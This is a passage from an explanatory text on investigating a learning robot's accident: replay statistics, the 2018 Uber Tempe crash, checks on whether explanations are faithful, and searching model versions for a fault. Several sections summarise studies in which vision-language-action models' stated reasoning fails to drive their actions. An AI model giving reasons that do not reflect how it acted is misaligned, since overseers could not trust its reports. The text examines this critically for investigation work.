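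The customer's recorded path remains a fair guess for a fraction of a second, because people usually need at least a fifth of a second to react to something they see. In the invented record, the safety program stopped the arm after target 22, about 0.7 seconds into the chunk. The customer had time to react during the swing, so even this one chunk is too long to replay without assuming how she would react.

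Engineers can reconstruct a simulated scene from a robot's log by estimating the shapes and positions of objects from its camera images and adding a model of the arm. They must guess what the log doesn't record, such as the weight of the bottle, the grip of its wet label, or what stood behind it. A reconstruction can also give the same result every time and still be wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, how closely those runs match the real world.

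The engineer can use Robot 7's log to check the simulator's accuracy in two ways. She can send the recorded commands to the simulated arm and measure how far its joints and the bottle stray from their recorded positions. She can also simulate images of moments for which she has real images, then give version 66 both sets with the same noise. If the two resulting chunks differ noticeably, the artificial look of the images is enough to change the policy's decisions. The 195 decisions before the accident are plenty for both checks, but they can't show how well the simulator predicts a knock.

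### Replaying a decision hundreds of times

When the outcome depends on chance, one replay says little. The engineer should decide what counts as a knock before she starts, for example any commanded path that passes through the bottle's recorded position. She then runs the decision many times with fresh noise and counts. If the true chance of a knock is p, the probability that n independent replays contain none is:

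(1 − p)^n

If version 66 has a 1 in 200 chance of knocking the bottle down on each attempt, the chance that it passes 100 replays of the accident is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The maker could then truthfully report that version 66 had passed all 100 replays, even though it can still knock the bottle down.

A clean result sets an upper limit on the chance of a knock. At the usual 95% confidence, the limit after n replays is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. After 100 replays without a knock, the chance is probably below 3%. If it were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A chance of 1 in 200 is only 0.5%, so the clean result is consistent with the accident. At that rate, the engineer needs 598 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one knock.

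At 190 milliseconds each, 598 open-loop replays take less than two minutes. Closed-loop replays of the whole episode take 195 seconds each if the simulator runs at normal speed, so 598 of them take about 32 hours. Starting each replay ten seconds before the accident would cut this to under two hours, but the engineer would have to set up the simulated shop as it was at that moment.

Chance and colleagues found the same problem. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs would miss the fault about 74% of the time. The researchers therefore used 1,000 runs and reported the worst deviation, because an average would have hidden the three bad runs.

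If the engineer finds three knocks in 1,000 replays, her best estimate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Such a low rate is no reason to doubt that the policy caused the accident. The sixteen robots make 460,800 decisions a day, so a movement with a one-in-a-million chance per decision would occur about every other day. The shop can also use the rate to estimate how often bottles will fall. If its robots met a similar arrangement of bottles ten times a day, a chance of 1 in 200 would mean a fallen bottle about every 20 days.

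The count reflects only the factors the engineer varied. If she keeps the images fixed and draws new noise for each replay, she measures the chance of a knock given those images. The chance that robot 7 would knock down a bottle during an ordinary afternoon also depends on where customers stand and which image reaches the policy first.

### What an exact replay needs

The engineer can check whether version 66 issued the recorded chunk without using statistics, if the log holds everything that affected the calculation. To reproduce the chunk to the last digit, she needs the fields in robot 7's decision record, plus the type and number of processors, the batch size and the versions of the numerical software. To rerun the robot's whole software, she also needs the time and order in which each program received its messages.

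She should test her set-up on the earlier decisions first. If it reproduces all 195 of them but fails on decision 196, the record of that moment is incomplete or wrong. If it also fails on many of the earlier ones, the fault is probably in the replay.

No log can guarantee an exact closed-loop replay once an action differs, because the log would have to contain events that never happened.

### The Tempe crash

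Investigators used all four kinds of replay after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car's human operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

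At the board's request, Uber played back the recorded sensor data. The table shows how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
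| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object and missed her steady movement across the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

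Just viewing the record explained a great deal in this case because Uber's programmers had given the software named categories and rules for predicting movement. Robot 7's policy has no such categories or rules.

The video from the crash was less reliable. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, police re-enacted the scene with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same Volvo towards her at 5 mph, could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). That driver was moving slowly and knew what to look for, so the test showed that the woman was visible, but not when a driver at normal speed would have noticed her.

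Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, the car had been running version 2018.071.3p1, and the later version was from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. According to the final report, this would have prevented the crash.

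That last step looks sound if the new software did brake when Uber said it would. The recorded data still fit until the braking starts, because the new software has not yet changed the car's movement. After that they no longer fit, but simple arithmetic gives the stopping distance. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and travelling at nearly 45 mph. Steady braking at 3 metres per second squared, less than half the old software's limit, would have stopped it in about 67 metres. It would not have reached the woman, so her reaction hardly matters.

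It is much less clear why the new software did better. It no longer discarded an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and it no longer held back emergency braking. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, it also contained "other changes". Uber could have found out which change mattered by making them one at a time and rerunning the data after each.

The report also doesn't mention a control run of the old software on the same data. If version 2018.071.3p1 had again switched between vehicle, bicycle and other, we could be more confident that the rerun reproduced the conditions of the crash. If it had recognised the pedestrian, the improvement might have come from the replay itself, perhaps because messages arrived in a more favourable order.

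Passing a replay of one crash is also weak evidence that the software would handle the next one, especially as Uber's engineers had known about this crash for six months. Software that often braked for harmless things like shadows could have passed the same test. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the changes, in tests at up to 25 mph. Replaying uneventful trips would test for false alarms at higher speeds, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB said only that some of the changes could have affected the outcome.

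Volvo ran a closed-loop simulation to test its emergency braking system, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it could not test how reliably the system would have recognised her on a dark road.

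Volvo's result also depends on what the woman would have done. Its system began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed her because braking delayed it until she had walked out of its way. The simulated woman always walked in a straight line at a constant speed, but in the crash video the real woman turned to look at the car about a second before it hit her. If she had stopped when she saw it braking, the car might still have hit her in some of those 17 cases. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed track with a motorised dummy and the same model of car. The car avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it, but this test could not show how a person would have reacted either.

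## Explaining a decision from the record

If the open-loop replay works, version 66 reproduces the recorded chunk from the recorded inputs and noise. The engineer then knows which policy swung the arm left, but not why it went left rather than right. Any of several methods can produce an explanation that sounds sensible. If a carton stands on the shelf to the right of the bottle in the invented shop, one such explanation is "the robot moved left to get round the carton".

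The sentence is useful to an investigator only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the action. A faithful explanation implies that the arm would have swung left less often without the carton. Marfil and colleagues borrow Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's distinction between seeing that two things occur together, doing something to find out its effect, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. A log shows that the carton and the swing occurred together. To find out whether the carton caused the swing, the engineer has to rerun the policy without the carton.

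### Explanations from the control structure

Many robots consist of separate programs that report what they are doing and whether they have failed. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to explain the behaviour of a home-assistance robot. The robot's five modules plan tasks, drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas, and each has its own explainer. The help-request explainer uses a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed, while the pizza explainer ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice. When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether the plan was invalid or a module failed, and if so calls the explainer for the relevant module. Otherwise a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

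The researchers set up 20 situations whose causes they knew, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's way. With three versions of each task and three wordings of each question, they obtained 180 explanations. HEXAR named the true cause in 97% of them and included a false statement in 7%. When all five explainers answered and a language model merged the results, the merged answers named the true cause in 92% of cases but included a false statement in 32%. In one case, the robot had stayed put because it was plugged into its charger. The merged answer gave this reason but added a planning error that had not occurred. Three of the researchers scored the answers themselves, but they did not know which system had produced each one.

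On robot 7, this method would explain the safety program well. That program compares a distance with a limit, so its explainer could report that the arm stopped after target 22 because a person was within 0.4 metres. But the customer asked about the swing. The policy issued a valid chunk and reported no failure, so a selector that prioritises failures might give her the reason for the stop instead. If the selector did choose the policy, the explainer would have only its input images and output target positions to work from.

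HEXAR's selector made one mistake in 180 questions, and the robot then replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question." An explainer for robot 7's policy should give the same reply unless someone adds a method that can examine the policy itself.

### Summaries of the log

A language model can also read the whole log and write an account of what happened. Love and colleagues describe an early example, REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song published in 2023. REFLECT turns the robot's plan, colour and depth images, and sound recordings into a written summary of events, then checks whether each step of the plan achieved its goal. If a step failed, a language model looks for the cause in how the robot carried it out. If every step succeeded, the model looks for a fault in the plan. Among later systems, RONAR adds readings from the robot's base and joints, and RACCOON gives the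 language model information only from the modules relevant to the question.

Love and colleagues tested this approach too, by giving one language model all the information that HEXAR used. The model named the true cause in 73% of its answers and included a false statement in 28%. It took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 for HEXAR. The model had only 14 billion parameters, so a larger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

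A larger model would not solve the main problem with robot 7, however. Suppose it writes that the robot "moved left to avoid a carton and stopped when a customer came too close". The safety-program field supports the claim about stopping, but no field gives a reason for moving left. The model had a picture of the carton and supplied the reason a person would probably have had for moving. The two claims sound equally certain, so a reader can't tell which one came from the record.

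The maker could require the language model to cite a field for every claim and label anything else as a guess. Such a summary is a quick way to assemble a timeline and suggest causes to test.

### The reasons a policy states for itself

Some VLAs generate text about the scene and the next movement, called a chain of thought, and use it along with the images to choose an action. Robot 7's policy doesn't do this, but suppose a different policy had generated "move left around the carton" just before the swing. That would look like better evidence than a summary, because the text existed before the arm moved and could have guided it.

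Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. For reasoning with a single step, their strictest condition for faithfulness comes down to:

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here o is the observation, z is the policy's own text, z′ is a replacement text, and a is the action. The condition holds only if the images do not affect the action once the text is fixed. A robot arm's policy could hardly meet this condition, since a sentence does not give a bottle's position to the millimetre. The practical question is how much the content of the text affects the movement.

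Checking that the text and the movement agree is easier. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can write text that fits its action perfectly and still compute the action without using the text.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found what looks like a case of this. They edited the text of four driving VLAs while keeping the images the same. Since any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

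Δ = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

D is the average distance between two planned paths. The table gives Δ in metres for three kinds of edit. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
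| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's planned path went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. But giving the model a decision from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than giving it a paraphrase of its own text. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images. An investigator who checked only for agreement would have wrongly concluded that the text determined the path.

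Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text, but its path went to the named side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This figure may be somewhat too low, because the researchers judged the side by where the path ended, so a car that edged left within its lane on a road bending right could be counted as going right.

A simulated robot arm did no better in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The model controlling it, DeepThinkVLA, writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten steps. When the reasoning called for a grasp or a release, the gripper's fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved 2 millimetres or less in the rest. Some of these small movements may be harmless, since the arm may still have been on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

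The researchers then replaced the text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. A test this small could have missed a true difference of up to about ten percentage points, but the results show no sign that the robot needed its stated reasons.

Other experiments have found large effects. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, had a driving model choose a navigation command, such as a direction. When they replaced its reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, its score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Reversing only the direction words in its own reasoning reduced the score to 16.8%. But when the same kind of model had to plan a path, the mismatched text raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A model can probably copy a one-word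 command from its reasoning, but it needs the images to place a path on the road.

Text may also matter more when the images don't make the goal clear. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA in scenes that fitted several possible tasks, with instructions that named the wrong objects. Supplying correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate.

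A single model can depend on its stated reasoning for some decisions and not for others. When Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo 1.5 towards more accurate reasoning, it slowed down more after statements about braking, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that contradictory reasoning left the same model's path unchanged, though in only one scene. An engineer would therefore need to test the robot's own policy on the kind of statement in question. Robot 7's arm swing was a choice of direction in space, and the evidence that such choices depend on stated reasoning is weak.

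Lin and colleagues trained a model to decide first and explain afterwards, and its navigation score rose to 74.5%. A company might reasonably prefer this design for its performance, but the explanations are unhelpful here because text that a model writes after a decision cannot have caused it.

### Changing what the robot saw

If an explanation names something in the scene, an engineer can test it by changing that thing in the recorded images and rerunning the policy.

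To test the claim about the carton, she first decides what counts as a swing to the left. She then removes the carton and its shadow from the three current images and from any of the 120 past frames that show the carton. As a control, she makes another set of images in which she removes a box of similar size from the far end of the shelf. She runs version 66 a thousand times on each set, with the same thousand draws of noise.

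Suppose the arm swings left 640 times with the original images, 610 times without the distant box and 120 times without the carton. Editing an image may by itself account for a change of about 3 percentage points, but removing the carton lowers the rate by 52 points, so the explanation passes the test. If the arm had still swung left 600 times without the carton, the explanation would have been false.

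This test can miss a real cause if another cause would have had the same effect. Suppose a cardboard sign also stood on the right, and either object was enough to send the arm left. Removing only the carton or only the sign would change nothing, so the engineer should also test removing both. A positive result does not explain why the policy learned to steer round cartons, which depends on its training data.

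The quality of the editing matters as well. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate three image-editing programs, and chose the one that best removed shadows and reflections along with the object. They also discarded scenes where a trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. When they removed an object that a model's text had named, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the planned path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, but the path stayed about the same.

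Foutter and colleagues did the reverse, adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. The best of four models responded properly in both its text and its path in only 7.6% of cases, as judged by another AI model. None of the driving models had trained on generated images, so the artificial pictures may partly explain the low score. The engineer's control for robot 7 guards against this problem by showing how the policy responds to an edit that should not matter.

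### Looking inside the network

The engineer can rerun version 66 on the saved inputs to recompute what happened inside the policy, which the decision record does not store. Many researchers start with attention, the weights that determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. Lin and colleagues found that in the model that reasoned before deciding, 18% of the attention during a navigation decision went to the images and 47% to text the model had already generated. In the model that decided first, 30% went to the images.

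A heat map of attention over robot 7's camera images might highlight the carton. This would suggest testing whether the carton caused the swing, but it would not show that it did, because later parts of the network may cancel or ignore the information.

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the internal activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in two VLAs that corresponded to concepts such as speed and direction. Strengthening some of these patterns changed the robots' movements, both in simulation and on a physical arm.

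The engineer could similarly look for a pattern that appears when an obstacle is on the right, suppress it in version 66 and count the left swings again. If they become rare, she has learned something about how the policy turned the image into a movement. But if she labels the pattern "obstacle on the right" and it also responds to dark shadows, her explanation is partly wrong. Suppressing it may also disturb other calculations, so she needs to suppress an unrelated pattern as a control.

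### Why an explanation expires

The finding that the carton caused the arm to swing left will always be true of version 66 in that situation. But the customer also wants to know whether the arm could swing left again, and by 14:52 the robots are switching to version 71. A later version may ignore the carton, or swing the arm left for another reason.

The two Alpamayo models in the table above show that further training can substantially change how the text influences a model. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design as the earlier Alpamayo-R1 but received additional training by trial and error. Deleting the text moved Alpamayo-R1's path 22 centimetres more than paraphrasing it did. For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference was half a centimetre. Inserting a decision from another scene had little effect on Alpamayo-R1 but a large effect on Alpamayo-1.5. An accurate account of how the text influenced Alpamayo-R1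 would therefore be wrong for Alpamayo-1.5.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a single design at different stages of training. Reasoning before deciding raised the navigation score from 63.7% to 68.9% at an early stage but lowered it from 73.5% to 72.1% at a later one.

An explanation can also become out of date even if its wording stays the same. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's answers in 200 driving scenes before and after trial-and-error training, and found that the paths often improved even where the text had not. Robot 7's hypothetical replacement might likewise keep writing "move left around the carton" after an update changed what determines its movements.

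A five-minute update is far shorter than these training runs and would usually change much less, but small changes can add up over a day. Every explanation should therefore include the model version, adaptation state and scene for which it was tested.

The engineer can then check whether the explanation still holds for later versions by repeating the carton test on them. At 190 milliseconds a run, 100 runs for each of the three sets of images take 57 seconds, so she could finish before the next update. With that many runs, she could tell if a difference of 52 percentage points had disappeared, but not if it had shrunk to 45.

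### Tracking importance while a model learns

Some methods update an explanation continuously as new data arrive. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*. It measures how much a model relies on a feature by replacing the feature's value with one from an earlier example and checking how much the error grows. The estimate at time t is:

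I_t = (1 − α) I_{t−1} + α [L(f_t(x̃_t), y_t) − L(f_t(x_t), y_t)]

Here f_t is the current model, x_t is the new input, x̃_t is the same input with the feature's value replaced, and y_t is the correct answer. L measures the error, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest example gets.

Suppose a model predicts where an arm should move, and the feature is the distance to the nearest person. The feature's importance so far is 2.0 centimetres, and α is 0.1. On the next example, the error is 1 centimetre with the true distance and 6 centimetres with a replacement value, so the new importance is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.3 centimetres. If an update then makes the model stop using the distance, replacing it no longer changes the error, but after one more example the estimate is still 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.07 centimetres.

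The estimate would need seven examples to fall by half. A smaller α makes it steadier but slower to change. With α at 0.001, it would need 693 examples. For a robot that makes one decision a second, that is over eleven minutes, in which the hypothetical server could issue two more versions of the policy. The running estimate would then average over several policies and might not describe any of them accurately.

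Fumagalli and colleagues tested iPFI on tables of data such as electricity-market records, and there appears to be no published trial of such methods on a learning robot policy. Applying them to one raises two difficulties. First, a robot seldom has a correct answer to compare each movement with, although the engineer could measure the change in the action chunk instead. Second, a VLA receives pixels, so changing a feature such as "distance to the nearest person" means editing the image, as in the carton test.

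Testing saved versions one at a time is better for an accident investigation. A running estimate would be more useful as an alarm. If the importance of people's positions began to fall, the shop could stop the updates before anyone was hurt.

### What explanations do for people

People seem to want explanations mainly when something has gone wrong or looks odd. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people videos of robots in seven kinds of situation, including errors, inability and breaches of social norms. Participants rated an explanation of why the robot acted as it did among the two best responses in every kind of situation except normal, successful behaviour. Love and colleagues took their test-case categories from this study, but measured only whether HEXAR's explanations were accurate and left the explanations' effect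 on users to later work.

It is less clear how far explanations help people predict what a robot will do. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, notes that people in earlier studies could learn complicated policies from demonstrations only up to a point. Her own participants learned how two simulated robots behaved on small grids, including a taxi that delivered a package while avoiding squares that carried a penalty. The results suggest that people remembered a policy better over time if they had also looked at examples of wrong behaviour and explained their own reasoning.

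Those policies were simple and never changed. What the shop's staff learned about robot 7 would go out of date, just as its manual would.

Explanations can raise trust without being informative. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. Some participants received real explanations, some received explanations that contained no information, and some received none. Participants trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The study was small, and it tested empty explanations, whereas a robot's explanations might be false, so it offers only indirect evidence about robots.

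In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that opened medicine bottles. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did. But the parts of the system that contributed most to its performance did not necessarily produce the most trusted explanations. People's trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is faithful, and the shop should test an explanation before giving it to the customer.

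If the carton test had gone as in the example, and a later version had passed its own check, the shop could tell her: "The arm moved towards you mainly because there was a carton on its other side. We checked this by removing the carton from the robot's recorded pictures, and the arm then moved your way much less often. The robots have newer software now, and we have repeated the check on it."

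## Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

The carton explains why version 66 swung the arm left at 14:32, but not why the same fleet had worked beside cartons without trouble the week before. Suppose that on crowded shelves, the arm's commanded path ran through a bottle in 2% of attempts last week and 10% this week. Learning is an obvious possible cause, because the server has issued hundreds of versions in between, but the adaptation state may also have changed, a part may have worn, a technician may have recalibrated a camera, or the shop may have rearranged its shelves.

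She should first check that the shop still measures failure the same way. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which tests robot policies on chains of instructions in simulation, gave every policy 360 steps per instruction. One policy, 3D Diffuser Actor, scored below its published result of 3.27 instructions per chain. With its usual 1,200 steps, it reached 3.62 in a check on 100 chains, so most of the shortfall came from the shorter limit. If the shop cut its episodes from five minutes to four, its failure rate would probably rise even if the robots had not changed.

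### Narrowing down the causes

Having sixteen robots helps, because they share a policy but not an arm, a memory or an aisle.

| Possible cause | Likely pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New parameters | All robots change after the same update | Run the old version on the same inputs |
| Changed adaptation state | One robot changes, and may recover after a restart | Clear its memory or restore its old calibration in a replay |
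| Worn or recalibrated hardware | One robot changes, whichever version it runs | Send two arms the same commands and compare their measured movements |
| Changed surroundings | Robots in one aisle change on the same day | Run the old version on the new scenes |

The patterns are only clues. A delivery of taller bottles to every aisle, for example, could look just like a bad update.

Yin and colleagues' edits to past video showed that memory alone can change a robot's action. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) states the condition formally. For some observation o, there are two histories h and h′ for which:

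π(· | o, h) ≠ π(· | o, h′)

To test whether stored memory caused the change, the engineer can swap this week's memory for last week's and compare the action chunks. If they match, the memory did not cause the change in that scene, though it might still affect the robot's actions in another.

The company may also have updated the software that runs the policy. *T1* (2026), a report on training language-model agents, separates this from learning by splitting the difference in an output's log-probability into two parts:

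[log π_new,A − log π_old,A] + [log π_old,A − log π_old,B]

A is the training software and B is the software that the agents ran on. The left bracket compares two versions of the policy in the same software, so it measures learning. The right bracket compares one version in both pieces of software and should ideally be zero. The left bracket tends to grow as a policy improves, so a slowly rising total is not a sign of a software fault.

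### Old and new policy on old and new inputs

To tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the policy or from its inputs, the engineer can run last week's and this week's versions of the policy on recorded inputs from both weeks. The failure rates here are invented.

| | Last week's inputs | This week's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's policy | 2% | 3% |
| This week's policy | 4% | 10% |

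On last week's inputs, the new policy adds 2 percentage points. With last week's policy, the new inputs add 1 point. If these effects simply added up, the new policy would fail on 5% of the new inputs. It fails on 10%, and the extra 5 points are an interaction:

10 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 5

Perhaps the shop started stocking taller bottles in the same week that the policy learned to reach across the shelf with less clearance. Either change alone does little harm.

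Because the policy and the inputs interact, it is misleading to ask how much of the increase the policy caused. If the engineer changes the policy first and then the inputs, the policy seems to account for 2 of the 8 points. If she changes the inputs first, it seems to account for 7. She could report the average, 4.5, but the table would be more useful to the shop. It shows that going back to last week's policy would cut the rate to 3%, and removing the tall bottles would cut it to 4%.

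Other results would point to a single cause. If the new policy failed 10% of the time on both weeks' inputs and the old policy failed 2% of the time on both, learning alone would be responsible. If all four rates stayed near 2% while bottles kept falling, the cause would be something other than the policy's commands, perhaps a worn joint.

The comparison has one weakness that more data cannot remove, because this week's policy was moving the arms when this week's images were taken. If that policy brings the gripper in low, last week's policy has to start from a position it might never have reached on its own, and some of the apparent effect of the shop is due to the policy. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) handles a similar problem by rerunning the policy from the states that each altered input leads to. The engineer can reduce the problem by using the earliest image in each episode that shows the bottle,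 or by running both versions at the same real shelf.

### How many trials a comparison needs

For two failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard formula for the number of trials per version is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 10%, n is about 137. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives about 356 for success rates of 60% and 70%. This n is larger even though the gap is slightly wider, because outcomes vary more when success and failure are almost equally likely.

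Each open-loop replay takes 190 milliseconds, so 137 of them take 26 seconds. The same number of five-minute attempts on one real robot would take over 11 hours. Measuring the interaction in the table takes more data because it combines the uncertainty of all four rates. The engineer would need about 560 trials for each rate.

The formula assumes the trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous work. If all 137 scenes came from one afternoon at one shelf, the engineer would learn much less from them than from 137 scenes from different days.

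She can learn more from the same number of trials by testing both versions on identical scenes. Suppose that, out of 137 scenes, only the new version fails in 11 and only the old version fails in one. The McNemar test, which *CALVIN-MAX* uses for some of its comparisons, uses only those 12 scenes. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

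Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that running 50 trials, looking at the result, and adding 50 more if it is unclear invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because every extra look is another chance to find a difference by luck. Their test, STEP, fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then decides after each pair of trials whether to stop. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. It can also compare one policy in two settings, such as the shop before and after a rearrangement. Scoring partial progress reduces the number of trials further, because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests that combined early stopping with such scores saved up to 50% of the evaluations on real robots and 70% in simulation.

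### Searching through the versions

If the policy is responsible, the engineer will want to know which update changed it. Many programmers use a tool called git bisect to answer the same question when a program stops working. The tool starts with a good version and a later bad one, tests a version halfway between them, and keeps the half that must contain the change, as described in *BISCEPTER* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in large systems.

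If the previous day's last version was sound and today's version 96 is faulty, the first faulty version could be any of today's 96. Repeatedly halving the range leaves at most 48 candidates, then 24, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1, so the search takes seven comparisons. With 137 trials for each of the seven tested versions and the sound one, the search needs 1,096 trials, compared with 13,152 for testing all 96 versions. On sixteen real robots, halving would take about 6 hours and testing all 96 about 69.

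In open-loop replay, however, the engineer could test all 96 versions in 42 minutes, and she would have good reason to. Wang and Hong (2025), in *Time Travel*, count a search as successful only if every step is right, since one wrong verdict sends all the later steps into the wrong half. A test with 80% power misses a faulty version one time in five, and it wrongly accuses a sound one about 2.5% of the time. If four of the seven tested versions are faulty, the chance that all seven verdicts are right is roughly:

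0.8⁴ × 0.975³ = 38%

A search with 137 trials per version would therefore usually end at the wrong update. About 410 trials per version would raise the chance of finding the right one to 95%.

*BISCEPTER* estimates how likely each change is to have caused the bug, then picks a test version with about half the probability on either side, instead of half the versions. The engineer could do the same by assigning a higher probability to updates that changed the policy's actions most. The search is simple in the invented shop because the versions form a single line. If robots trained separate copies that a server later merged, the history would branch. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (2023) notes that finding the best order of tests in a branching history is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large history.

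### When performance rises and falls

Halving assumes that every version before some version k is good and every version from k onwards is bad, a condition that Wang and Hong state formally. If a good version follows a bad one, the search may still end at a real change, but not necessarily the one that matters.

Suppose the example policy is faulty in versions 30 to 44, works correctly in versions 45 to 61, and is faulty again from version 62. The engineer tests version 48, finds no fault, rules out all earlier versions, and traces the fault to version 62. She would then look for the cause in the data that produced version 62, although the robots may have learned the faulty behaviour at version 30 and only partly lost it.

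Engineers should expect such reversals, which are common in training. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), which studies a model that does not control a robot, the image-based scores were higher after 100 training iterations than after 125. In robotics, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a VLA that can lose its ability at a task while it learns by trial and error. A search for the point where behaviour changed can only compare saved versions, and some runs in that paper saved a checkpoint only every fifth iteration.

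The engineer can avoid this problem by testing versions from across the whole day before narrowing the search. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a test for cyber-defence software, scored checkpoints from every hundredth update on the same 100 episodes. The learning curves of two training set-ups crossed, so a single measurement would have given a misleading ranking. In the shop, the engineer could test every eighth version, which would take 12 tests, and then test the versions in between wherever the rate jumps. She could still miss a fault that appeared and disappeared within the 40 minutes between tests.

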